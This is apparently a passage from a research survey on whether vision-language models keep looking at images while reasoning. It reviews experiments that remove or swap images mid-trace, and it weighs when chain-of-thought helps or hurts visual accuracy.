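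The researchers repeated several experiments on InternVL3-14B, another instruct model. Reasoned answers again needed the image longer than direct ones, and a first reply that gave the colours again protected accuracy. Blocking the question tokens made a difference only when the later knockout began at the start of the response, so the lasting effect in Qwen2.5-VL-32B may not generalise to other models. They didn't establish that the result with identical opening words also holds in InternVL3.

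### Removing the image after a fixed number of tokens

In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis tested a wider range of questions, covering mathematics (WeMath), logic puzzles (LogicVista), visual illusions and misleading premises (HallusionBench), and a general mixture (MMStar). They tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL, three sizes of InternVL3.5, and Molmo2-8B, deleting the image from each model's cache after 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens.

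The paper doesn't specify whether these were instruct or thinking models, but they were almost certainly instruct. The prompt asked for a brief description of the thought process, and Qwen3-VL-4B wrote only 109 tokens on average on HallusionBench. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, an earlier study by the same research group, used models of the same families and sizes and described them as instruction-tuned.

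The table gives accuracy, followed in brackets by the average share of the input prompt that the removal deleted.

| Model and benchmark | Image kept | Removed after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, WeMath | 72.3% | 64.6% (32%) | 69.9% (28%) | 71.7% (11%) | 72.0% (7%) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista | 51.6% | 27.9% (42%) | 35.5% (40%) | 46.0% (38%) | 47.5% (28%) |
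| Qwen3-VL-8B, HallusionBench | 73.8% | 73.9% (54%) | 73.6% (23%) | 73.9% (1%) | 73.8% (0.1%) |

Removing the image early hurts performance on mathematics and logic a lot, while removing it later hurts less. Sammani and Deligiannis identify 200 tokens as a generally good point to remove the image, and infer that the models depend on it much less by then.

Part of this recovery occurs only because many responses end before the image is removed. If a model finishes after 150 tokens, removing the image after 200 changes nothing. The figures in brackets show only roughly how often this happens, because a response counts as zero if it ended before the removal or if the removal made it longer than usual. On HallusionBench, the share of the prompt deleted falls from 54% to 1% between 50 and 200 tokens, so the result at 200 tokens is almost no evidence of whether the model still needs the image.

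The result at 50 tokens on the same benchmark is more meaningful. The image makes up only part of the prompt, so a 54% average reduction means that more than half of the responses were still being generated at that point, yet accuracy stayed the same. For these yes-or-no questions, the model seems to have got what it needed from the image within 50 tokens, although it may have settled on its answer by then.

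LogicVista gives a stronger test of late removal because the largest Qwen model wrote longer responses there. When the image was removed at 300 tokens, at least 28% of the responses were unfinished, and accuracy fell four points below normal. Responses that had already ended could not have contributed to that drop, so accuracy on the unfinished ones must have fallen by about 14 points if they made up 28% of the total, or about eight points if they made up half. So the model was still using the image after 300 tokens on some of these puzzles.

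The same study also removed the image from only the upper layers, before the response began. For Qwen3-VL-8B on WeMath, removing it from the last five layers left accuracy at 73.1%, while removing it from the last 15 lowered accuracy to 52.1%. The model has 36 layers, so it appears to do much of its reading of the image in the middle of the network. Because the removal also affects the question tokens, the result doesn't show how much of that reading happens during the chain of thought.

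### Models trained to reason

In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier experiment on QVQ-72B-Preview, a model trained to reason. They divided its reasoning traces into eight equal parts, kept one or more parts from the start, and had the model finish without the image. They reset the cache at the cut, so the model had only the text of the question and the partial trace. They used questions from MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, and excluded the 30.9% that the model could answer from text alone.

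The model answered 43.1% of the remaining questions correctly when it had the image throughout, and 40.9% when the image was removed halfway through. Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20 points. So by the midpoint, the model could answer almost as well from its written trace alone as from the trace and the image together.

Sun and colleagues call this visual forgetting and conclude that the model relies too much on its own text, but the experiment doesn't show that the reliance is excessive. A model that has correctly copied the lengths and angles from a diagram can finish the calculation without it. Some traces may also have contained the answer by the midpoint. To show forgetting, the researchers would need questions that the model got wrong because it didn't look at the image again.

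Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with long videos and a newer thinking model in *Do VLMs Need to Keep Looking at Long Videos While They Reason?* They used Qwen3.6-27B in thinking mode, where its responses averaged more than 3,000 tokens. They hid the video from the model's attention after a fixed number of tokens and measured its accuracy on questions about lectures and short films.

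| When the video disappeared | Lectures | Short films |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 85.8% | 71.3% |
| Before the response | 69.0% | 65.3% |
| After 64 tokens | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| After 128 tokens | 75.8% | 68.1% |
| After 256 tokens | 80.8% | 67.9% |
| After 512 tokens | 85.8% | 71.7% |

The model typically still had most of its response to write at 512 tokens, so the absence of a loss at that point is not trivial. Removing the lecture videos after 64 tokens also increased the average response length from 3,425 tokens to 5,344, but the extra reasoning didn't make up for the missing video.

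The researchers then asked the model to take timestamped notes before reasoning, and hid the video once it had finished them. The notes usually took fewer than 200 tokens. Accuracy was 83.2% on lectures and 70.9% on films, two and four points higher than when they hid the video at the same point without notes. Keeping the video visible after the notes added no significant benefit. Accuracy fell sharply when they replaced the notes with ones about another video.

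That last result directly tests whether the model's answer depends on the text. A model that had already settled on its answer should have been able to ignore the wrong notes. But the prompt told the model to answer from its notes, which may have made it rely on them more than on an ordinary trace.

Only 16 of Qwen3.6-27B's 64 layers use ordinary attention and keep a key-value cache. The other 48 carry a running summary of everything the model has read, including the video, and hiding the video left this summary untouched. Li and colleagues therefore also tested Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, which uses ordinary attention in every layer. Hiding the video before the response lowered this model's accuracy too, while hiding it at the point where notes would have ended made little difference.

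### An explanation that fits most of the results

The simplest explanation for these results is that the model reads the image early in its response, writes down what it needs, and then works mainly from its own text.

"Early" is better defined by what the model has written than by how many tokens it has used. The loss from removing the image faded by 32 tokens for simple counting questions about photographs and by about 64 for coloured shapes. It took 512 tokens to fade for questions about lectures, and some logic puzzles still required the image after 300. These figures come from different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the task, but they are consistent with the idea that a model needs the image for longer when it has more to write down.

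*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* proposes a slightly different explanation, in which the first generated tokens store visual information in their internal states and later tokens rely on those states. Removing the image from the cache leaves these states in place, so it can't show whether the model relies on them or on facts it has written down. Sun and colleagues' restart can, because it discards the states and keeps only the words. The small loss at the midpoint suggests that, at least for QVQ, the words written by then were nearly enough.

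There is also evidence that text preserves specific facts rather than a general memory of the image. In *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. For each of 80 images, they picked two facts and wrote an earlier reply that mentioned only one. They then asked about each fact with the image unavailable and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the right answer and a wrong one.

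The model could use the fact mentioned in the reply. For 79 of the 80 images, having that fact in the text made the image less useful for answering the later question. The study found no reliable sign that the stored states held the omitted fact in a form that helped the model choose the right answer. The same pattern appeared in Idefics3-8B, a model from another family.

This can be reconciled with Osaka and colleagues' finding that the question tokens pass on more than the visible words. In the quadrant experiment, the question tokens took in image information as the model processed the question it had to answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the earlier text was about one fact and the later question was about another. A model may well collect unwritten information for the current question without storing a full description of the image for later ones.

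A thinking model can run into the same difficulty when a user asks a second question. In *Keep the Reasoning, Read the Image*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking questions about charts while a memory-saving method deleted cache entries that seemed unimportant. The method lowered the model's score by 8.3 points when a question came first, and by 24.3 points when the same question followed a long answer to another question about the chart. By then, the method had deleted 97.9% of the image's entries. Protecting a small number of them recovered 17.7 of the lost points, so the entries still held information the model could use for the second answer, even if it could have finished the first without them.

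### What a zero loss cannot show

A model can be using the image even when blocking it makes no difference, as shown by the fallback that Salazar and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL-4B, mentioned earlier. When the model names an object, the last token before the answer normally gets information directly from the image tokens. Yet when the researchers blocked that token's access to the image, accuracy did not fall on either drawings of shapes or photographs.

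The model had a second copy of the information in the states of its question tokens. To demonstrate this, the researchers replaced the image with random noise but gave the model the question-token states it had computed with the real image present. It still named the object correctly in every drawing and in 82% of the photographs.

Blocking the question tokens from the image had a much larger effect on some tasks, lowering accuracy by 34.9 points on questions about the relative position of two objects in a photograph. A knockout can therefore find a pathway the model needs but miss one it uses and can do without. The answers were single words with no reasoning trace, so these results don't establish how often the same compensation happens in a long response.

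The same problem applies to direct answers in the counting experiments. These answers survived when the tokens after the question could not read the image, which shows that the information in the question tokens was enough. Those later tokens might still read the image under normal conditions. The problem also applies when the image is removed late in a trace. A model might normally check the image near the end, and rely on its written list when it can't.

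Swapping the image's states for those of an altered picture is a better test of normal use than removing them, because removal can cause another pathway to compensate. If the model were still relying on the image after writing the colours, the swap should have shifted at least some answers towards the wrong count. Osaka and colleagues found no increase in such answers. But the text in that experiment still described the original picture, so the model may have used both and given more weight to the text.

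An average loss of zero can also hide individual answers that changed in opposite directions, and small samples add further uncertainty. Osaka and colleagues give a formula for the case where no answer changes in any of n examples, in which the 95% upper limit on the true rate of change is:

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

Even if all 85 answers stayed the same, the image could still matter in about 4.2% of responses.

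## Does "let me check the image again" lead to a second look?

Removing the image late in a trace often does little harm to a model's performance, yet the model may still write that it is checking the image. If such remarks lead to a second look, the model should detect when the image no longer matches what it has written. Shi and colleagues tested this in their VisualSwap experiment by changing the image just before the check.

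### Changing the picture before the check

The model first answers a question about an image, writing out its reasoning. The researchers then replace the image with a nearly identical one that has a different answer, add "Wait, let me check the figure again" to the end of the response, and let the model continue. In one pair, an angle in a geometry diagram changes from 60 degrees to 50. A model that looks again should read 50 and redo its calculation. In the paper's example of a failure, the model still uses 60 and repeats its original answer.

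Osaka and colleagues replaced only the image's stored states, but here the model processes its whole input again with the new image. This recomputes the states of the question and the trace too, so only the words of the trace carry information about the old image.

The researchers built a test set of 800 image pairs, VS-Bench, using 200 questions from each of four benchmarks: MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision (competition mathematics) and MMMU-Pro. Annotators used an image generator to change the detail that decides the answer, and kept the two images the same size so that the number of image tokens didn't change. Five volunteers each compared 50 pairs and found the relevant difference every time.

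All 15 models lost accuracy after the swap. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which image of each pair the 88.8% belongs to, but the model scored 84.4% on the other, so it lost at least 50 percentage points either way. Of the 675 questions it got right before the swap, it switched to the new correct answer on 228.

The images in each pair are very similar, so another test swapped in a picture unrelated to the question. The 235B thinking model's output mentioned the change in only 36% of cases, compared with 70% for the instruct version.

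### Is reasoning training to blame?

Shi and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly three times as vulnerable as instruct models. For example, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points, while the instruct version lost 17.9. But thinking models usually start with higher scores, so their scores have more room to fall. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap.

| Model | Instruct version | Thinking version |
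|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% → 46.6% | 76.0% → 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 70.5% → 49.6% | 81.1% → 26.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% → 61.8% | 84.9% → 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1% → 61.3% | 88.8% → 34.1% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 63.3% → 29.0% | 79.9% → 19.6% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4% → 21.4% | 69.8% → 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.6% → 29.4% | OpenVLThinker: 50.4% → 28.6%; VL-Rethinker: 56.8% → 27.5% |

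After the swap, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and its two reasoning descendants score within two points of each other, so the descendants' larger drops mostly reflect their higher starting scores. The training may still contribute to the drops, since VL-Rethinker lost all of its improvement on these questions after the swap. Kimi-VL's thinking version dropped much more than its instruct version but was still more accurate after the swap.

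In the Qwen3-VL pairs, however, the thinking version did worse after the swap at every size, by 10 to 27 points, and a higher starting score can't explain that.

In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) reran the swap on the same 800 pairs with 16 models. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly when shown each image alone, which removes most of the problem with starting scores. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B still gave the old image's answer in 56% of cases, compared with 28% for the instruct version. For the 32B versions, the figures were 47% and 20%. Responses stopped at 256 tokens, which may have cut off some corrections by the thinking models, so the true gap could be smaller.

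The effect of model size also depends on the measure. Between 8B and 235B, the drop grew from 39.4 to 54.6 points in Qwen3-VL's thinking models but shrank slightly in its instruct models, from 22.5 to 19.9. Accuracy after the swap hardly changed for the thinking models and rose by 15 points for the instruct models. So the larger thinking models were better at reading an image they saw alone, but no better at using a new image to correct what they had already written. In a more encouraging result from Fan and colleagues, the thinking model gave the new image's answer 16% of the time at 8B and 32% at 32B.

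The length of the trace is another possible cause, since thinking models write more. Shi and colleagues tested this by keeping only the first part of each trace before the swap. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-235B on MathVerse:

| Share of the trace kept | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 96.5% |
| 25% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| 50% | 77.0% | 39.0% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 27.0% |
| All | 63.5% | 22.5% |

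The first quarter of the trace did more damage in the thinking model than the whole trace did in the instruct model. But a quarter of a thinking trace may well be longer than a complete instruct trace, and it may already state the misleading measurement several times. Without a comparison at equal lengths, we can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the longer traces it produces.

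The content of the text matters more than its length. When Fan and colleagues deleted the sentences that held observations, numbers or deductions, the models gave the new image's answer 60% of the time on average, up from 14%. Deleting about the same amount of other text raised the rate only to 16%. The rules for choosing sentences were broad, covering any sentence with a number or the word "so", so the first deletion removed most of the reasoning. Deleting only the stated final answer made little difference on average to which answer the models preferred, so they were not simply copying their earlier conclusion.

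### A check phrase and a request to check

The problem might be that models treat the added sentence differently from one they wrote themselves. Shi and colleagues therefore also tried swapping the image where the model had written a check phrase itself. The thinking models scored about the same as before, at 35.2% for 8B and 35.3% for 235B. The instruct models did worse than with the added sentence, falling from 46.6% to 34.9% at 8B and from 61.3% to 53.1% at 235B.

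With natural phrases, the gap between the two 8B models disappears, but an 18-point gap remains between the 235B models. The instruct models wrote their check phrases only because their system prompt included an instruction to reflect, so this comparison isn't entirely natural either.

To test whether the check phrase has any effect, Fan and colleagues replaced it with "Let me continue the reasoning" and left everything else unchanged. In the four Qwen3-VL models they tested, the rates of giving the new and the old answer changed by less than one point. The two phrases seem to have the same effect at the end of a complete trace.

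A request from the user had a much larger effect. When Shi and colleagues ended the model's response and added a new user turn, "Check the image again and re-examine", Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's score rose from 34.1% to 85.4%, about its normal level, and the 8B thinking model's rose from 36.6% to 67.5%. The models could therefore read the new image even with the old trace still in the conversation.

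The researchers then tested what made the difference. An empty user turn barely helped the 235B thinking model (37.9%). A notice resembling a system error, which included the words "Image hash mismatch", raised its score to 47.8% even though it appeared inside the model's own response. The researchers describe this notice as meaningful but unusually worded. It also indicates that something is wrong with the image, which the ordinary check phrase does not. A user's request for another check may imply something similar, because people tend to ask when they suspect a mistake.

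The recovery isn't equally strong everywhere. When Fan and colleagues asked the question again in a new user turn, Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct still gave the old answer in 40% of cases. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the new answer in only 23%, but this need not contradict the earlier result, because it gave the old answer in just 7% and neither answer in about 70%. It also mostly gave neither answer in another of their tests, which hid the entire old trace and capped responses at 256 tokens. A thinking model that restarts its reasoning can easily reach that limit before it answers.

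### Is too little attention the cause?

*Look Again, Think Slowly* (Jian, Wu and colleagues) had already linked weak visual reflection to a quick drop in attention to the image as responses get longer. Shi and colleagues explain the swap results in a similar way. They compared attention to the image in the 100 tokens before and after each kind of prompt, and it rose more after a user's request than after the model's own check phrase.

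The attention score still rose clearly after the check phrase. In one middle layer of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, it went from 2.5 to 5.0 after the phrase, and from 1.8 to 6.5 after the user's request. The scores were closer in the 235B thinking model, where the user's request led to between 18% and 29% more attention than the check phrase in three of the four reported layers, and almost exactly the same amount in the fourth. This difference in attention is small compared with the 51-point gap in accuracy.

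Shi and colleagues also doubled the attention weights on image tokens in every layer and head while the model continued writing after the swap. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% for the 8B thinking model and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the instruct model, so more attention to the image can reduce the old trace's influence. But the thinking model remained 21 points below its normal score, so attention is at most part of the explanation.

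### Images do not change mid-thought

In ordinary use, nobody replaces the image while a model is reasoning about it. The trace normally describes the image the model still has, often accurately, so relying on it may be a sensible way to save work. Relying on the trace fails in VisualSwap because VisualSwap replaces the image, a situation the model has probably never encountered in training. The objection also fits the recovery after a user's request, since the request gives the model a reason to doubt the trace.

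But a swap leaves the model with the same kind of conflict as a misreading. In both cases, the trace gives the angle as 60 degrees and the diagram shows 50. If a check misses the mismatch after a swap, it is unlikely to find one caused by a misreading. Misreadings should often be harder to correct, because whatever caused the first one (a blurred label, perhaps) may cause it again, whereas the model could read most of the swapped images correctly when it saw them alone.

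The reply would be fairly speculative without evidence from unchanged images, some of which Fan and colleagues provide. They collected questions that models had answered incorrectly under normal conditions, then asked the models to check, with the mistaken trace either left in place or removed.

| Model | Errors corrected with the trace kept | With the trace removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 34.7% | 52.9% |
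| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 20.8% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 42.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 25.6% | 52.0% |

Some of the corrections in the right-hand column are due to chance, because the model got a second attempt. This doesn't weaken the comparison much, since the model also got another attempt when it kept its trace. Keeping the old text prevented corrections the model could otherwise have made. These errors may include mistakes of logic as well as misreadings of the image, a distinction *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) draws when it labels moments of reflection. A later section covers how these moments change over a trace.

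In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) introduced a visual error without changing the image. They planted one false sentence about the image at the start of the thinking section, such as one giving the wrong colour for a person's cap. They tested ten open-weight reasoning models on 3,000 questions about photographs, charts and mathematics problems shown as images. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly both without a planted sentence and with a true one.

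On photographs, the models recovered the right answer in 50% of cases on average and gave the answer implied by the false sentence in 46%. Accuracy was 94% when the inserted sentence had no factual content, so the insertion itself did little harm. Recovery was higher on charts (69%) and mathematics (78%). On photographs where the model had been more than 99% sure of its answer, recovery was only 47.5%, so doubt about the picture doesn't explain the failures.

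When the researchers replaced the photograph with a written description that contained the correct fact, average recovery rose from 50% to 86%. So the models could overrule a sentence in their own thinking, but they did so less often when the evidence was in an image. The models differed widely on the photograph questions. Gemma-4-26B recovered on 84% of them and ERNIE-4.5-VL on 16%.

A planted sentence is still artificial, since the model didn't write it and may treat it as a given fact. Lyu and colleagues reworded it as an observation beginning "Looking at the image", which lowered recovery on photographs for all ten models. Claiming to have looked seems to make another look less likely, or at least less effective.

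Their results also cast doubt on attention as a general explanation. Attention to the image was usually about as high in traces that followed the false sentence as in traces that recovered. Doubling that attention had helped Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking a lot after a swap, but in InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B it changed recovery by between −2.7 and +4.7 points. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of conflict, so extra attention may help against a long outdated trace but not against a single false claim.

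In this setting, adding "Let me check this condition against the image" right after the false sentence raised recovery on photographs for every model, by 2 to 15 points. Fan and colleagues may have seen no benefit because their phrase came after a full trace, when the model had already built a calculation on the old facts. But when the planted sentence was true, the early check sometimes led models to abandon correct answers, and Kimi-VL-A3B kept only 78% of its correct answers on charts.

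### When a second look disagrees with the first

Models sometimes write something new when they return to an unchanged image, but the new observation is not more reliable. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?*, studied traces from four thinking models on four benchmarks. They counted a "look" whenever a model made a statement about the image, so their data can't show whether the model attended to the image again before writing the statement.

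In 42% of the traces, the model made two contradictory statements about the same thing without marking either as a mistake. Human annotators who checked the statements against the images found that, from one look to the next, a correct statement became wrong in 4.2% of cases and a wrong one became correct in 4.0%. This gives the objection some support, because the model's first reading was right about as often as its latest.

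The models tended to follow whatever they had written last. Ma and colleagues took a correct and an incorrect statement from the same trace and added both at the end. Accuracy was 82.8% when the correct statement came last and 20.9% when the incorrect one did.

Accuracy in the second case rose to 66.6% with an added sentence, written in the model's own voice, stating that its claims about a named object and attribute disagreed and that it would check again. The same addition barely changed accuracy (81.8%) when the correct claim came last. Simply switching to the other claim would have lowered accuracy there, so the model must have used the image or the rest of its trace to choose between the two.

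This hint resembles an ordinary check phrase, and it needed no user turn. But Claude Opus 5.5, not the model itself, located the contradiction. The researchers later replaced Claude with a small trained detector. On traces with conflicts from the CV-Bench benchmark, the detector's specific hints raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy from 65.8% to 78.1%, while a generic hint raised it only to 70.6%.

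## Where does reasoning help, and where does it hurt?

Models often stick to a misreading once they have written it down, yet developers train them to write long traces because traces raise scores on many tests. Whether a trace helps depends on the kind of question and on the comparison. Papers often merge two comparisons. One runs the same model with and without a trace. The other compares a reasoning model with the model it was trained from, or a thinking version with an instruct version.

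*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. Its 1,600 questions are about overlapping shapes, such as whether one is in front of the other, in pictures where neither size nor height reveals the answer.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct version | 78.9% | 77.3% |
| Thinking version | 88.7% | 87.3% |

The trace lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points in both the thinking and instruct versions, which is small enough to be chance. The thinking version scored ten points higher than the instruct version with or without a trace. Comparing the thinking version with a trace to the instruct version without one gives a gain of 8.4 points, which a reader might well credit to the trace even though the trace contributed none of it.

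Neither comparison measures how much a model uses the image. A gain shows that the trace or the training helped, but the improvement could be in arithmetic. A loss could come from misreading the image, reasoning that drifts away from the question, or an answer format that the scoring program rejects.

### Mathematics gains, counting loses

*Look Light, Think Heavy* tests 14 non-reasoning and eight reasoning models on 12 tasks. The table gives changes in percentage points. The first column is the average effect of a trace on non-reasoning models, and the second compares Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

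| Task | Trace or no trace | Gemini, thinking or not |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 | +18.0 |
| Several images | +4.9 | +3.7 |
| Science | +2.9 | +10.5 |
| Logic puzzles | +1.9 | +8.8 |
| Hallucination tests | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| Reading text in images | +0.8 | −2.0 |
| Spatial reasoning | +0.6 | −8.3 |
| General mixture | +0.5 | +2.4 |
| Algorithmic puzzles | +0.2 | +24.7 |
| General knowledge | −3.3 | +10.5 |
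| Visual grounding | −4.6 | −1.3 |
| Counting | −4.8 | +8.5 |

Reasoning may help with questions about several images because the models tended to describe each image and then reason from the descriptions. The same habit can hurt counting. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered "nine" when asked directly how many items a picture contained, but when it wrote out its reasoning first, it listed seven vehicles and answered "seven".

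In visual grounding, a model gives the coordinates of a box around a described object. Some of the loss on this task may come from formatting, because the prompt didn't specify how to write the coordinates. In the paper's example, the model's answer after a reasoning trace gives two opposite corners of the box, while the reference answer gives one corner with a width and a height. Most tasks also had only 200 questions, so 4.8 points in counting is about ten questions per model.

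For the second comparison, the researchers paired six of the eight reasoning models with their starting models. Averaged over all tasks, the differences were:

| Reasoning model | Change from starting model |
|---|---|
| QVQ-72B-Preview | −2.3 |
| VL-Rethinker-72B | −1.8 |
| MM-Eureka-32B | −0.1 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | +0.6 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | +6.3 |

The paper suggests that the open models were trained too narrowly on mathematics. It describes Gemini's gains as consistent, but Gemini's spatial reasoning score fell by 8.3 points. Gemini's counting improved, whereas prompting the non-reasoning models to write out their reasoning made their counting worse. The effect of such prompting is therefore a poor guide to the effect of reasoning training.

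### Is the visual part the weak part?

To find out where models go wrong, the same researchers split problems into sub-questions. In one geometry problem, the visual sub-question asks how two triangles are related (they are similar), and the textual one asks the model to solve the equation that follows. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the sub-questions and GPT-4.1 checked them. Human reviewers then judged 93.0% of the mathematical sub-questions and 88.5% of the logical ones to be sound.

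Models scored about 20 points higher on the textual sub-questions than on the visual ones. In mathematics, accuracy on the visual sub-questions also correlated more closely with accuracy on the full problems (0.84, against 0.70 for the textual ones). The researchers conclude that visual reasoning is the bottleneck. The 20-point gap is fair evidence for this, but the correlations add little, because with at most 22 models the difference between them could easily be chance. Recognising similar triangles also requires some geometry, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to see the lines.

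They then divided each trace into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model reconsidered what is in the picture (visual reflection, such as "let me double-check the image") or a step of its argument (verbal reflection). Verbal reflection peaked around the middle of the trace, while visual reflection declined steadily. When the researchers hid crucial details behind a mosaic, both kinds of reflection became more frequent, but the models still rarely declined to answer.

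The decline is in written remarks, which is consistent with a model that records early the information it needs. The failure to decline is more worrying because the picture no longer contained the answer in those cases.

### Spatial questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 benchmarks about positions, depth, viewpoints and movement. Eight were reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which allows both comparisons. The figures are average accuracy.

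| Model | With a trace | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (starting model) | 59.7% | 62.7% |
| Vision-G1 | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| GThinker | 62.5% | 39.4% |
| TreeVGR | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| VL-Rethinker | 61.0% | 62.2% |
| ViGoRL | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| Vision-R1 | 58.9% | 59.6% |
| R1-Onevision | 46.9% | 47.8% |

The paper's headline result is that seven of the eight reasoning models fail to beat their starting model, though two of the seven fall short by less than 0.2 points. This result compares the reasoning models' answers after writing a trace with the starting model's direct answers. When the starting model also has to write a trace, six of the eight beat it. Reasoning training therefore seems to have made traces less harmful on these questions, but not very useful.

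When they don't reason first (right-hand column), ViGoRL and TreeVGR answer about as well as the starting model, so nearly all of their deficit appears only when they reason. R1-Onevision is about 15 points behind the starting model's direct answers in both columns, so something else about its training, or the way it formats answers, must be responsible. GThinker's drop to 39.4% is a format failure, since without its usual prompt it often produced blank lines until it ran out of space.

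Averages over 13 benchmarks also hide large gains and losses on individual benchmarks. When TreeVGR produced a reasoning trace, it scored nine points higher than the starting model's direct answers on MindCube, which asks about a scene shown from several viewpoints, and nine points lower on the 3D part of CV-Bench.

Larger models without reasoning training lost accuracy too. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 67.1% to 64.5% with a trace, and InternVL3.5-38B from 66.4% to 61.9%. More than half of InternVL3.5-38B's loss came from two of the 13 benchmarks. On one of them, MMSIBench, it scored 12.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its responses probably didn't contain a usable answer. All the results for the smaller InternVL3-8B are doubtful, because it scored 57% on the 3D part of CV-Bench, whereas Zhang measured 85.5% on that benchmark's depth questions.

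A further test replaced every picture with plain grey. Seven of the eight reasoning models scored between 41% and 44%, against 38.8% for guessing and 38.6% for the starting model. Vision-G1, the only one to beat its starting model on real pictures, had the highest score on the grey images. It may therefore have learned, in part, to guess from the wording of a question.

Kancheti and colleagues then added the option "cannot determine". The starting model chose it 76% of the time when answering directly and 43% with a reasoning trace, while the reasoning models chose it between 6% and 48% of the time. Some of this difference could come from following instructions, since ViGoRL's usual prompt says to pick the most relevant option when the answer is unclear.

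### When writing a description pays off

Zhang offers an explanation for why the effect changes sign from one model to another. When a model writes that the circle is in front of the square, its answer usually follows that sentence. A trace should then help if the written sentences are true more often than the direct answers are right. On the questions where the model states such a relation:

change in accuracy = (W − D) + A

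W is the share of written relations that are true, D is the accuracy of direct answers, and A is what the model gains or loses between the written relation and the final answer.

Qwen3-VL-32B was right 96.3% of the time on the overlapping shapes without a trace and 90.3% of the time with one. Only 90.6% of the relations it wrote were true. Molmo-7B-D's written relations were more accurate than its direct answers (93.0% against 88.1%), but its accuracy with a trace was only 75.1%. It sometimes contradicted what it had written, for example by writing that F was in front of K and then answering "no" when asked whether K was behind F.

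Reasoning traces improved the scores of two reasoning models from other families, MiMo-VL-7B-RL by 5.7 points and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking by 8.2. In both cases, the relations written in the trace were more accurate than the direct answers. InternVL3.5-38B, an instruct model, gained 11.6 points. Its direct answers had relied heavily on the rule that lower objects are closer, which was useless in these pictures, and it relied on the rule less when it wrote out its reasoning.

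The formula fits the data used to fill it in by construction, so that fit isn't evidence for it. The better evidence comes from photographs, where the difference W − D alone predicted the change in accuracy to within 1.3 points on average. Zhang also tested two other explanations in eight open models. Replacing the trace with neutral text of the same length, and then closing the model's turn, changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points. Showing the image again after the trace recovered at most 0.8 points. So in these models the losses came mostly from what the trace stated, rather than from its length or a lack of access to the image.

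Another experiment mirrored the photograph left to right but kept the rationale the model had written for the original, with its conclusion removed. When seven instruct models answered directly, without a rationale, mirroring reduced how often they gave their original answer by an average of 70 points. With the old rationale in place, the reduction was 3.4 points. These rationales were short, prompted traces about a single relation, where one sentence can be enough to determine the answer.

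### How do current models compare?

The models in *Look Light, Think Heavy* date from 2024 and 2025. Reasoning still helps newer models in some cases and hurts them in others, although large losses are less common. On a wider set of 2,850 spatial questions, Zhang found that a reasoning trace lowered the accuracy of the instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B from 91.1% to 87.6% and that of the thinking version from 92.8% to 91.4%.

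Kancheti and colleagues found a similarly small difference in the thinking version, which averaged 65.4% when asked to reason and 66.1% when not. Asking lowered accuracy on seven benchmarks and raised it on five. But a thinking model may write a trace even when the prompt doesn't request one, so these scores may not compare reasoning with no reasoning. The same caveat applies to GPT-5, which scored 69.0% with the request and 69.7% without.

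Six closed models that Zhang tested often reasoned in hidden text before giving a supposedly direct answer. On a harder set of overlapping shapes, asking them to show their reasoning changed their accuracy by −1.6 to +1.9 points. Turning on hidden reasoning made Qwen3.8-Max somewhat worse at judging which shape was in front and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash somewhat better.

The closed models differed more when Zhang kept their written rationale but swapped the picture. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon mostly followed the new picture, while Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 mostly followed their old text. The second group ran with reasoning switched off, though, so the split may come more from whether the models reasoned while answering than from differences between the models themselves.

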